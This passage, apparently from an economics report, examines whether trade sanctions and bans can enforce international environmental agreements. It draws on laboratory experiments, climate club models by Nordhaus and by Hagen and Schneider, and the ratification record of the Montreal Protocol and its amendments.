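| Multilateral, high | 50%, then 95% | 98%, then 99% | 21.4, then 21.6 |
| Unilateral, low | 100%, then 75% | 58%, then 72% | 10.8, then 12.4 |
| Multilateral, low | 40%, then 75% | 100%, then 100% | 14, then 14 |

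More contributions did not always make a group better off. In the unilateral low version, students contributed 46 per cent of the time in the first block, when there was no linkage, and earned an average of 11.3 points a round. All 20 groups then linked. Contributions rose to 58 per cent, but the average payoff fell to 10.8 because the tariffs between contributors and non-contributors took away more points than the extra contributions added.

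These failures also tended to last. In 15 of 18 cases where a unilateral group linked and failed to coordinate, it either failed again or gave up linkage. Multilateral groups that did not link at first often did so later, and they lost less by waiting. Average payoffs across all groups were higher under the multilateral rule when trade gains were low, but not significantly different when trade gains were high, because the unilateral groups linked sooner and mostly succeeded. The worst-performing quarter of groups, however, did better under the multilateral rule in both versions.

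Half or more of the multilateral groups rejected linkage at the first vote, even though voting for it seemed to have no downside. One explanation is that some students did not expect linkage to change how people played. A student who thinks the others choose their cards at random will prefer to keep the issues separate and play black, since this combines free riding with free trade. In a questionnaire after the game, students under the multilateral rule who had never played the linked game expected much the same behaviour in both games, while those who had played it expected a difference. Votes for linkage were also more common among multilateral students whose partners had contributed little in the first round. However, because students completed the questionnaire after playing, their answers may partly reflect that experience.

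In two further sets of groups, the requirement for three or four votes still applied, but everyone could play either card afterwards. These groups did no better than the unilateral groups. In the low version, only 40 per cent linked after the last vote, compared with 75 per cent when supporters had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, the journal version of the work, that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. A conference that merely votes for trade restrictions would provide the majority but not the commitment.

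### Groups that stay in the prisoner's dilemma

A treaty that governments can enforce may be less efficient than one they cannot. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015; journal version 2017) tested whether people would accept that loss of efficiency in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*. In the study, 300 students in Magdeburg played in groups of five. Most groups voted four times, by simple majority, on which of two games to play for the next five rounds.

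One game was the prisoner's dilemma from the first five-country table, in which everyone gets 10 points if all contribute and 5 if nobody does. The other was a tipping game in which a student who did not contribute got 5 points whatever the others did. Full contribution in the tipping game was also worth 10 points each for some groups, but only 8 for others, because each contributor got 2 points less. The lower payoff represents a rule that is easier to enforce but wasteful, such as a requirement to use a particular technology. The tipping point was 1.5 in the 10-point version and 2.5 in the 8-point version.

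When the maximum payoff in the tipping game was 10, 11 of 20 groups chose it over the prisoner's dilemma at the first vote. The other nine switched to it at the second, and no group switched back. When the maximum was only 8, all 20 groups began with the prisoner's dilemma, and ten never left it. Contributions in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 39 per cent in the first block to 10 per cent in the last. The groups that chose the tipping game ended every block with everyone contributing.

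The groups that stayed with the prisoner's dilemma had usually cooperated somewhat better than the ones that switched. They earned enough to keep hoping for 10 points each, and so missed the reliable 8 points in the tipping game. Perhaps they differed in other ways and would have failed in the tipping game too. But some students had voted for the prisoner's dilemma both before and after their group switched, and three-quarters of them earned more in the tipping game that the majority had forced on them.

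Another 20 groups had to play each game once before they could vote. Five of them failed to coordinate in the tipping game. None of those five ever chose it again, but the other 15 all did. Groups that had voted for the more expensive tipping game always coordinated in it, probably because the votes were public. A student who could see that three others wanted the game could expect them to contribute.

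The experimenters compare the reluctant groups with the governments that negotiated limits on oil pollution from ships. For more than fifty years, governments tried to restrict the amount of oil that tankers discharged. In the 1970s they switched to a design standard that kept oil and ballast water apart, and ports could turn away tankers that did not meet it. The standard cost more than discharge limits, but the limits were hard to monitor. The comparison is loose because the students did not have this monitoring problem and could see after every round who had contributed.

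### From students to states

Nobody can observe which states would have joined the ozone treaty without its trade ban. In a laboratory, groups can face the same payoffs under different rules, so a consistent difference in behaviour is good evidence that the rule matters. The experiments show that people can fail to coordinate even when they know the payoffs exactly, and that a binding threshold helps them do so. Governments know their payoffs much less well, so they probably wouldn't find coordination easy without such a threshold.

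The experiments cannot show whether a real treaty is a coordination game, because the experimenters chose payoffs that made trade worth more than free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg say that whether this holds for a problem like climate change needs further research. They also set each threshold knowing the tipping point, whereas negotiators would have to estimate it from disputed figures about what trade is worth to each country.

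Real countries also differ in ways the students did not. A large economy may lose little by trading mostly within its own borders, and if it stays out, the market inside the treaty can be too small to attract others. The experiment also omits leakage. Barrett and Dannenberg expect that leakage would discourage a few countries from acting without trade restrictions, but would also give them more reason to adopt such restrictions.

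Students in the game could not talk, offer one another money or propose different terms. Governments can do all three, which may make coordination easier. They also have to answer to exporters and voters, and the officials who negotiate a treaty may not be in office when it takes effect. A student who voted for linkage under the multilateral rule had to contribute for five rounds, whereas a government can break its promise, or give notice and withdraw.

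The tariffs in the linked game were also automatic. Each student's payoff included the loss of trade with those who had played the other card, so no student had to decide whether to give up that trade to punish a free rider.

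## Whether members would carry out the threat

Unlike the students, treaty members have to cut off trade themselves, by turning away goods their consumers want or stopping sales their companies profit from.

A threat to cut trade is at least more believable than a threat to withdraw the public good. In the first five-country table, if four countries contribute and one does not, the four get 8 points each and the free rider gets 13. The four could stop contributing until the fifth agrees to contribute, but that would reduce every country's payoff to 5. According to game theory's "folk theorems", patient players who keep meeting can sustain cooperation with threats like this. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. Once the four have stopped contributing, all four would do better by starting again, and the fifth country knows it. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) compares such punishments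 to a doomsday device.

### When a ban saves more than it costs

Members have an interest in banning trade with non-members if the ban would prevent enough leakage, the movement of production to non-members, to make up for the lost trade. Barrett modelled this in a 1997 article, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*. The countries in his model are identical and trade in segmented markets, so a firm decides separately how much to sell in each country. When members have an interest in imposing the ban, the threat of it, combined with a minimum participation clause, may bring in every country, as Hagen and Schneider note in their review of earlier work in *Boon or Bane?* (2017), and members then never have to restrict any trade.

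The following invented example applies this idea to two countries, A and B, each with one firm that can sell in both. The price in each country is 12 minus the number of units sold there, and each firm chooses how much to sell in each country to maximize its profit, given what the other sells. A unit costs nothing to make with a polluting process and 3 with a clean one. Each unit made with the polluting process does 3.5 of damage to each country. A country's payoff is its firm's profit, plus the difference between the most its consumers would have paid for what they buy and what they actually pay, minus the damage it suffers.

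| Situation | A's payoff | B's payoff | Polluting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pollute, free trade | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Only A cleans up, free trade | −2.5 | 39.5 | 10 |
| Only A cleans up, and bans trade with B | 9.4 | 33 | 6 |
| Both clean up, free trade | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Under free trade, the decision whether to clean up is a prisoner's dilemma. When country A cleans up alone, its firm's costs rise and country B's firm expands from 8 units to 10.

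If A then bans trade with B, A's consumers pay 7.5 per unit instead of 5, and its firm loses its export sales but faces no competitor at home. Overall, A loses about 2.1 on trade. But B's polluting output falls from 10 units to 6, which reduces the damage to A by 14. The ban leaves A about 12 better off, so B should expect A to impose it. B gets 33 if it stays out and 36 if it joins, so it joins and trade continues.

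The ban prevents 4 units of polluting output at a cost of about 2.1, so it is worth imposing only if each unit does A at least 0.53 of damage. If B's pollution came from something that it does not export, such as power stations serving its own cities, A would lose the trade without preventing any of the damage.

The ban also affects producers and consumers in the member country differently. In the example, the profit of A's firm rises from 8 to about 20, while A's consumers lose about 14. A government that listens more to producers than to consumers may therefore impose a ban even when the country as a whole loses. But if an important domestic industry depends on the imported good, it can press the government not to impose one.

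### Severe penalties and reluctant punishers

The more a state gains by free riding, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Larger penalties usually cost more to impose, so Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good.

A low tariff can be an exception, because it can benefit a large importing country by making foreign sellers cut their prices. In a simple model, according to Hagen and Schneider, this gain grows in proportion to the tariff rate, but the loss from discouraging trade grows with the square of the rate. For example, if a tariff of t per cent brings a country a gain of 4t and a loss of t²/2, the country is 8 better off with a tariff of 4 per cent, breaks even at 8 per cent and loses 24 at 12 per cent. If it takes a 12 per cent tariff to bring an outsider in, the threat is not credible unless the country has another reason to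 carry it out, such as limiting leakage.

A penalty can also hurt some of the punishers and benefit others. The Kyoto Protocol allowed countries to trade emission permits, and under compliance rules agreed in 2001, the other members could suspend a country from this trade if it exceeded its emission limit. Barrett, citing work by Steffen Kallbekken and Jon Hovi, doubts that they would do so in some of the most important cases. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt buyers, while suspending a large buyer would lower the price and hurt sellers. If the price rose from €20 to €30, a country that needed to buy 50 million permits would pay another €500 million because of someone else's breach. Sellers would profit from the same price rise, so the penalty could divide the countries that had complied.

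The WTO leaves retaliation to the country harmed by the breach, and Barrett argues that such retaliation harms only the target. This is slightly overstated, since European buyers of Florida citrus would also have paid for the EU's tariffs. But the EU could choose products on which tariffs would hurt the United States politically and do the EU little damage.

Kyoto's main penalty depended on the cooperation of the country being punished and required no action by other countries. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to make an extra cut of 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a more generous limit for that period as a condition of joining the next agreement, or fail to comply again.

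Even a penalty that members would impose can have an unintended effect on a treaty, because states that expect effective penalties may negotiate weaker obligations to avoid incurring them.

Members also need other countries to accept their right to punish. Barrett shows how sensitive governments are about this by describing what happened when Britain brought climate change before the United Nations Security Council. China, Russia and the United States were indifferent. Many countries without a seat on the Council were angry, because they wanted the issue to stay with the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. The debate ended without a resolution or a statement. Britain was not proposing a trade penalty, so the case is only indirect evidence. But if a debate in the Security Council can cause such resentment, a tariff imposed by a self-appointed group may well provoke retaliation,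 and a member that would otherwise gain from the tariff may then lose by it.

### A climate club without retaliation

Nordhaus looked for a penalty that members would want to impose. In his proposed climate club, members keep their domestic carbon prices at or above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content. His estimates suggest that small tariffs would benefit members.

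To test the proposal, he modelled 15 countries and regions, using their output, emissions and trade in 2011. In the model, countries consider only their own economic interests, and a club is stable if no country or group of countries would do better by changing sides. The computer starts with one set of members, picks countries at random to join or leave, and keeps the change if every country that switched gains from it. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement or returns to an earlier set.

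Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent, making 44 combinations. In each case, he set the carbon price equal to the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does worldwide.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emission cut if everyone joins | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Low tariffs bring everyone in |
| $25 | 18% | 2 to 3% is enough for full participation |
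| $50 | 36% | 5% or more achieves over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring everyone in |

In Nordhaus's model, no country joined the club without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. When he started the model with the industrialised countries that had binding limits under Kyoto, that club also collapsed. At a carbon price of $50, a 2 per cent tariff was too low to keep a club stable, and the model kept switching between groups of about three members.

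A higher carbon price needs a higher tariff to get countries to join, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff costs an outsider the same amount. At medium tariff rates, a target carbon price of $100 produces a lower average price worldwide than a target of $50, because most countries choose to pay the tariff rather than join. South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, joins in 45 per cent of the cases with a tariff, compared with 83 per cent for the European Union and 70 per cent for the United States.

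Nordhaus also calculates whether the United States would join a club of all the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a tariff of 4 per cent, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining.

Most of that change depends on other countries not retaliating. By joining, the United States avoids $15.6 billion in losses from the club's tariffs and gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on countries still outside, if those countries do not impose tariffs in return. That gain is about 70 per cent of its trade incentive to join.

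Nordhaus assumes that governments would change international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. He finds that even countries that plan to stay out would generally prefer a club with modest tariffs to no club, because they benefit from the members' emission cuts. That gives them a reason to accept the club, but not to give up retaliation if they could tax the members' goods and still benefit from the emission cuts.

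Estimated participation also changed considerably at the two higher carbon prices when Nordhaus varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three. He presents the model as an extended example, and warns that a club is worth having only if its climate benefits justify the danger to the trading system.

### How retaliation changes the results

Hagen and Schneider compare outcomes with no tariffs, with tariffs imposed only by members, and with tariffs that outsiders match. They use the same 15 regions as Nordhaus, but a more detailed model of production and trade. They calculate the payoffs for all 32,767 possible clubs, then check whether any single member would rather leave or any single outsider would rather join. Unlike in Nordhaus's model, each club's carbon price equals the combined damage that a tonne of emissions does to its members, so the price rises as the club grows.

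Retaliation raises the tariff needed to hold a worldwide club together:

| Global damage per tonne | Lowest tariff for a stable worldwide club, no retaliation | The same, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 1% | 1% |
| $25 | 2% | 3% |
| $50 | 5% | 6% |
| $100 | 10% | None up to 10% |

These differences look small, but they concern a club that every country has already joined, so they do not show how such a club could form. With retaliation, staying out is also a stable choice for every country in every scenario. With a 2 per cent tariff and damage of $25 per tonne, starting a club alone would then cost the United States about $10 billion and China about $30 billion. Without retaliation, each would gain by starting one.

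The tipping-point formula with retaliation suggests that a trade war helps hold a large club together but weakens a small one. If all countries were the same size, the club would need to include about half of them for a trade war to help it. In the more realistic model, Hagen and Schneider put the threshold well above half of world output.

The model also includes clubs that are stable without tariffs, though they cut emissions by only about 1 per cent. When damage is $12.50 per tonne, such a club accounts for 58 per cent of world output, which is enough for tariffs to help it grow. At $25, it could grow only with tariffs above 7 per cent. At $50 and $100, it accounts for only 32 per cent of world output, and if it introduced tariffs and outsiders retaliated, its members would leave until none were left.

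The journal version by Hagen and Schneider (2021) confirms this threshold effect and adds that a larger club is not always better for the world, because the losses from trade barriers may exceed the benefits of the extra emission cuts. In a summary of the article, they describe both Europe and the United States as indispensable if trade sanctions are to work. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *New Publication*, they argued in 2022 that small climate clubs should not use such sanctions at all. They still see sanctions as useful for keeping members from leaving a global club.

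Some models with retaliation give less discouraging results. Hagen and Schneider cite a 2016 study by Christoph Böhringer and colleagues in which each outsider can join, retaliate or do nothing, and carbon tariffs still improve the prospects for cooperation. But that study did not test whether members would then want to leave the club. In 2017 Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford examined whether tariffs could bring the United States back into the Paris climate agreement. They found that even a trade war was not a credible threat against a country with so much market power.

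In both Nordhaus's model and Hagen and Schneider's, members impose tariffs automatically, so neither model tests whether governments would choose to impose them. Outsiders in Hagen and Schneider's model also retaliate automatically, whereas some real governments might not retaliate, to avoid a trade war. Hagen and Schneider's results therefore show the danger if members impose tariffs and outsiders retaliate, but not whether either would do so.

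A club could also demand less of outsiders, so that more of them give in to a moderate tariff. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) extends Nordhaus's model with a second tier of countries, which avoid tariffs if their carbon price is at least a fixed fraction of the first tier's average. This gives first-tier countries a reason to cut their own emissions more, because when they raise their carbon price, the second tier has to raise its price too. In the model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the EU, and worldwide emission cuts are four and a half times what they would be without coordination.

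### Embargoes among unequal countries

A complete embargo is more severe than these tariffs and can harm some members much more than others. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) model whether the threat of an embargo would keep two groups of countries in a global agreement. The groups differ in their demand for fuel and in the harm they suffer from climate change. Depending on how much they differ and on other assumptions, the embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases, the threat would hold an otherwise unstable agreement together if every country believed it, but the members would not want to carry it out.

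Payments between members can make the threat credible in some of these cases. Suppose an embargo would cost one group of members 5 and save another group 9. The first group would refuse to take part, but if the second paid it 6 to join, the first would gain 1 overall and the second would gain 3.

Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his model because they can make a club unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the others more than 110, and so on. Payments are therefore more useful if the treaty fixes them in advance than if members can renegotiate them whenever they need to enforce the embargo.

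Trade sanctions can also weaken a different threat, a country's refusal to act unless others do. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* argues that sanctions can impede cooperation because they reduce what a country loses by acting alone. In the earlier two-country example, A would lose by cleaning up alone under free trade, so it can credibly refuse to clean up unless B does too. B would rather agree, since it gets 36 if both clean up and 8 if both pollute. If A can ban trade, however, it does slightly better by cleaning up alone than if both pollute. B then knows that A will clean up anyway and that it can get 33 by staying out. B still joins to get 36, but its gain from joining falls from 28 to 3.

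### Goods that members can afford to refuse or withhold

An import ban is most credible when the good itself causes the harm. If a non-party makes CFCs for export, a ban by members reduces how much it can profitably produce. For carbon dioxide, the link between trade and harm is often much weaker. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but Nordhaus notes that the United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates. Refusing to buy that electricity would hardly affect American emissions.

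Members are also more likely to carry out the threat if they can make the good themselves or have a substitute for it. In the two-country example, A's firm replaces some of the imports from B. If A had no firm, its consumers would lose the product altogether, and A would impose the ban only if it valued avoiding the damage much more highly.

Companies may even support a ban that closes one of their markets if it opens another. Barrett points out that the firms making ozone-destroying chemicals were also best placed to make the replacements.

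A ban on a narrow group of goods limits how much trade the members give up, but the outsider may lose too little to change its mind unless it depends heavily on those goods. Producing nearly anything emits greenhouse gases, so sanctions to reduce emissions might have to cover a great deal of trade. Barrett fears that such broad sanctions could threaten the trading system.

Export bans, including the proposed restrictions on AI chips, cost members sales, and members gain only if outsiders can do less harm without the goods. Suppose members sell a non-party 100 units at a profit of 2 each, and the non-party's use of each unit does them harm worth 5. A ban would cost them 200 in profit. If the non-party cannot replace the goods, the ban prevents harm worth 500, which exceeds the lost profit. If the non-party can make or buy 70 units elsewhere, the ban prevents harm worth only 150, and members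 would do better to keep selling. The ban is therefore worth imposing only if the non-party can replace fewer than 60 units.

Each member may still be tempted to break an export ban that benefits the members as a group. Suppose each unit sold causes 5 in harm, shared equally among ten members. The country that sells it earns 2 in profit and suffers only 0.5 in harm, while the other nine bear the remaining 4.5. Each member would therefore prefer to keep selling while the others stop, so the treaty also needs a way to detect and punish sales by its own members.

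## What the bans did for participation in the ozone treaty

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade bans may explain this, but governments had other reasons to join. A fund paid for developing countries to give up the chemicals, manufacturers found replacements, some of the largest producers came to favour international limits, and an intact ozone layer protects each country's own people.

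### The ratification record

When the Protocol took effect in 1989, its parties accounted for most of the world's CFC consumption, but most countries had not yet joined. The table shows how membership grew. The 1997 counts come from the OECD, and those for September 1999 come from DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000). The average waiting times and most of the completion dates come from Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman's *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (2023). The completion date for the original treaty comes from the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

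| Agreement | Members, 1997 | Members, September 1999 | All states in by | Average years to ratify, developed countries | Average years to ratify, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 163 | 170 | 2009 | 4.67 | 6.93 |
| London Amendment (1990) | 116 | 136 | 2012 | 4.42 | 7.83 |
| Copenhagen Amendment (1992) | 72 | 99 | 2012 | 5.43 | 7.92 |
| Montreal Amendment (1997) | – | 24 | 2014 | – | – |
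| Beijing Amendment (1999) | – | – | 2014 | – | – |

On average, developed countries joined the Protocol in about 1992 and developing countries in about 1994, although a few very late joiners pull these averages up. The ban alone can hardly explain why the first large members joined, because when they committed themselves there was no group of members that could shut them out.

For the countries that followed, universal membership is weak evidence for or against the bans' effect. If a state joins because it fears losing trade, members never cut it off, so its trade looks the same as that of a state that joined out of concern for the ozone layer. Members did apply the bans to latecomers in the 1990s. But the states with the most to lose had the most reason to join before the bans began, so the latecomers probably included many that cared little about this trade. A study of latecomers alone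 would then underestimate what the threat achieved.

Researchers therefore have to look for indirect signs, such as whether countries joined sooner when their trading partners had joined.

### The timing of ratifications

The most detailed attempt to do this is Wagner's *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (2016). It models the treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. Membership becomes more attractive over time, so the main question is when a country joins.

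When some countries ratify the treaty, others may wait and free ride on their protection of the ozone layer. But they have reason to join sooner if others' membership makes staying out more costly, as it does under a trade ban. Ratifications are strategic substitutes in the first case and strategic complements in the second. Wagner uses the dates on which countries ratified to estimate which effect was stronger, and by how much.

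Each state's ratification of the Montreal Protocol strongly encouraged other states to ratify. According to *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on treaty ratification by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, this effect shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days, which implies a typical wait of between four and five years.

To find the source of the effect, Wagner used the estimated model to calculate what countries would have done under different conditions. Bellelli and colleagues report that trade and economic dependence mattered most, ahead of fairness and damage to a country's reputation and its cooperation on other issues. They put the contribution of trade relationships at 11 per cent of the time to ratification. If both percentages refer to the same waiting time, trade accounts for about 190 of the 208 days.

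The direction of this result supports Barrett's theory, in which joining becomes more attractive as membership grows, but six or seven months is a modest gain for a treaty that took two decades to reach every state. However, because the model assumes that the benefits of membership grow over time, it is better suited to estimating how much sooner countries joined than to identifying those that would never have joined without the ban.

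Trade relationships could also have influenced participation for reasons other than the trade ban. A government might follow its main trading partner because the partner's customers want products without CFCs, or because the two governments work closely together. Countries also follow one another into treaties for reasons unrelated to trade. In a sample of 258 environmental agreements, Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab found that a country was up to 80 per cent more likely to ratify if all its neighbours had done so.

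A comparison of treaties gives more reason to think the ban mattered. Eric Neumayer examined six agreements and 175 countries. A country's imports and exports helped explain ratification only for the three agreements that restrict trade, which were the Montreal Protocol, the CITES convention on endangered species and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals. Trade made no significant difference for the Kyoto Protocol or for two agreements on biodiversity and biosafety. If countries that trade more were just more cooperative, they should have been quicker to join those as well. Still, a country that trades a lot has more at stake in any agreement about trade, whether or not the agreement penalises outsiders.

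Countries may also have been less tempted to free ride than the theory assumes. Bellelli and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Kurt Beron and colleagues that found only weak incentives to free ride on the Montreal Protocol. Countries may have expected to benefit enough from their own cuts to make them worthwhile. If so, a small loss of trade could have been enough to bring in a hesitant government, but the same loss might have no effect in a treaty that costs its members more.

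### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

China and India were the hardest test for the bans. Both could produce their own CFCs, and forecasts at the time suggested they would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. Neither joined when the import ban began in January 1990. According to DeSombre, the only major CFC-using developing countries in the treaty before the London meeting that year were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

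At that meeting the parties agreed to create what became the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals and processes. China joined the treaty soon afterwards, and India in 1992. DeSombre concludes that the ten-year delay and the trade bans had not been enough to bring in the large producers, and that the Fund made universal membership possible.

Developing countries also had a real say in how the Fund spent money. They held half of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and a vote passed only with a majority of both developed and developing countries. By early 1999 developed countries had paid in more than $847 million, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. The United States had at first opposed the Fund because it feared setting a precedent for other environmental treaties.

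The order of events supports DeSombre's conclusion but does not rule out that the bans also had an effect. China and India joined after the parties had agreed to the London Amendment, which both established the Fund and extended the export ban to all parties. Evidence from other treaties shows that money can attract members without a trade ban. Bellelli and colleagues report that Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi studied 220 treaties and found that countries were more likely to ratify those that offered financial or technical help to developing countries.

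The trade explanation fits smaller importers better. DeSombre argues that for countries that wanted to use the chemicals but did not make them, joining was the obvious way to secure supplies. Colombia, for example, obtained its exemption five weeks before the export ban began. The timing is consistent with wanting to protect its supplies, but it does not prove that Colombia joined for that reason.

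The Fund also made the bans more effective. If China and India had stayed out, the small importer in the earlier example could have bought its 500 tonnes from them, and a trading bloc of non-parties could have formed. Once both had joined, an importer outside the treaty had far fewer places to buy. The Fund may therefore have helped bring in countries that joined mainly to keep their supplies, and it is hard to divide the credit between the Fund and the bans.

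The bans may have kept the Fund's cost down. *Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, argues that developing countries did not exploit their strong bargaining position in the negotiations over payments. The prospect of losing trade is one possible reason, but these countries may also have lacked information or a common strategy.

Joining also required little of developing countries at first. Their CFC freeze, set at the average level of 1995 to 1997, took effect only in July 1999. Until then they could keep increasing their consumption within the treaty's per-person limit. A country that used more CFCs from 1995 to 1997 would have a higher freeze level, and it could expect the Fund to help pay for the phase-out later.

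China showed how a member could take advantage of this. In 1996 it asked the Fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. The treaty's rules allowed this, but the executive committee later restricted such funding. By 1999 China was producing 90 per cent of the world's halons, and DeSombre was still unsure whether the large developing countries would phase out the chemicals, and at what price. Much of the membership growth of the 1990s therefore shows that countries will join when they have a decade before any cuts begin and others help with the cost. It provides less evidence about whether a trade ban can bring them into a treaty with immediate and expensive obligations.

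### Substitutes and the chemical companies

CFCs were not yet easy to replace in 1987, which weakens another explanation for participation, that countries gave up little by joining. DuPont, a major CFC manufacturer, had stopped looking for new substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when governments were already negotiating. That year the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American industry group, said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. DeSombre finds no sign that the companies were secretly developing any.

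Companies developed substitutes for CFCs quickly once governments had agreed on limits. In 1988 companies including AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced substitutes for use in electronics, food packaging and other products. Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and companies had reason to develop them only because the treaty guaranteed customers. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, also finds that the Protocol increased research and innovation on alternatives.

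Cheap substitutes probably help explain why later members joined the treaty, though they cannot explain why the first members agreed to it. As more countries joined, the market for substitutes grew, companies had more reason to improve them, and the next country could expect a cheaper phase-out. Early ratifications could have encouraged later ones in this way even without a trade ban.

National taxes also helped. In 1990 the United States began to tax the chemicals according to the damage they did to the ozone layer. The rate for the most common CFCs rose from $1.37 per pound to $5.35 by 1995, and by the mid-1990s many of the chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax.

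The producers' interests help explain why the United States supported the treaty. American companies expected strict limits at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. During the Montreal negotiations, DuPont and the Alliance called for international regulation. Companies developing substitutes could also expect to sell them abroad, and much of the Fund's money later paid for equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in developed countries.

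DeSombre considers these conditions hard to repeat. The chemicals were man-made and specific, with more limited uses than the substances behind many newer environmental problems. The scientific uncertainty was easier to resolve. Above all, the companies that had caused much of the damage could profit by replacing their own products. A trade ban would have to overcome much stronger opposition if the treaty only reduced the main producers' sales.

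DeSombre also warns that the Fund set a precedent that may make later treaties harder to negotiate. By 2000, every major global environmental agreement since Montreal had promised developing countries similar help. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 went further and made their obligations depend on whether developed countries provide the promised money and technology. Ending the use of a few industrial chemicals was cheap compared with dealing with climate change, so the same offer could cost donors far more under other treaties.

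### Smuggling and breaches by members

A trade ban works only if customs officers can enforce it, and in the 1990s they had great difficulty keeping illegal CFCs out of developed countries. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of goods smuggled. By industry estimates, up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market.

Smuggling CFCs was profitable because of differences between countries. Developing countries could still produce CFCs after developed countries had to stop, and Russia, which ended production late, was a suspected source of much of the illegal supply. In the United States, the tax and the phase-out made legal CFCs scarce and expensive, while millions of cars had air conditioners designed to use them. Converting an air conditioner to another chemical cost between $200 and $800, so garages could make money by refilling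 it with smuggled CFCs.

Officials could not easily tell a legal shipment from an illegal one. Members could still trade recycled CFCs, which are difficult to distinguish from new ones. Smugglers could also declare that a cargo was only passing through the United States to another country, then unload it before it left. In 1997 the parties responded by agreeing on a licensing system for trade in the chemicals.

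Most of this smuggling, as DeSombre describes it, supplied buyers in member states, so it is not direct evidence that non-parties evaded the export ban. But a non-party could have used the same false papers, and the more easily it could do so, the less it would have lost by staying out of the treaty.

DeSombre expected the black market to shrink as old car air conditioners wore out, and argued that the benefits of the taxes and the longer deadlines for developing countries outweighed the harm from smuggling. Developing countries would not have accepted the treaty without those deadlines.

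The parties can suspend the rights of a member that breaks the treaty's rules, including its right to trade in the chemicals. By 2022 they had never done so, according to Lundberg and colleagues, even though researchers had reported in 2019 that China was producing more CFC-11 in violation of its obligations. The parties usually respond to a breach with assistance or a warning. A country may therefore join the treaty because it worries about losing trade, but still doubt that it will lose anything by breaking the rules.

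### Evidence from the later amendments

Developing countries took an average of 7.92 years to ratify the Copenhagen Amendment, about a month longer than the 7.83 years they took to ratify the London Amendment. If the trade bans decided when these countries ratified, the gap should have been noticeably larger, because they had no identified use for the chemicals under Copenhagen's first ban, while London's ban covered industrial chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride.

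The comparison is rough because the amendments imposed different obligations, and some governments may have ratified both at once to save time. Developed countries took a year longer to ratify the Copenhagen Amendment, but there is little sign that the bans on particular chemicals determined how quickly developing countries ratified.

Broader trade pressure may have had more effect. Lundberg and colleagues studied regional trade agreements, 44 of which require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The first two, the North American Free Trade Agreement and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, took effect in 1994. For each of four amendments, the researchers estimated how a country's chance of ratifying in a given year changed with the number of trade agreements it belonged to and the number of ozone clauses in them. They used two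 statistical methods, which give these ranges:

| Amendment | Higher chance of ratifying with another trade agreement | Higher chance of ratifying with another ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing | 8–48% | 16–77% |

If a country had a 10 per cent chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year, one more trade agreement would raise that chance to about 14 per cent. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that countries ratified sooner to protect their gains from freer trade. An ozone clause can put much more trade at risk than Article 4 does, because a country that breaks it may face retaliation against many kinds of goods.

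The width of the ranges shows how much the results depend on the method. A government that is opening its economy may become more willing to join environmental treaties at the same time, and the method can't fully separate the two. The researchers left out the original Protocol because most countries had joined before these clauses became available. Their results therefore concern states that ratified amendments late, and they don't explain how the treaty gained its first members.

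The clauses also seem to have affected countries' use of the chemicals. After signing a trade agreement without an ozone clause, countries consumed more CFCs and halons, though on average still less than the Protocol allowed. Consumption did not rise in this way after countries signed agreements with a clause. For these chemicals, it made no difference whether members could enforce the clause through the agreement's own dispute procedure.

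The Kigali Amendment on HFCs shows that participation can be high before any trade ban begins. Its ban cannot start until 2033, but by November 2025, nine years after its adoption, 169 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, or about 85 per cent. The London Amendment had 136 ratifications nine years after its adoption, or 80 per cent of the Protocol's parties at the time, and its trade bans had by then been in force for six years.

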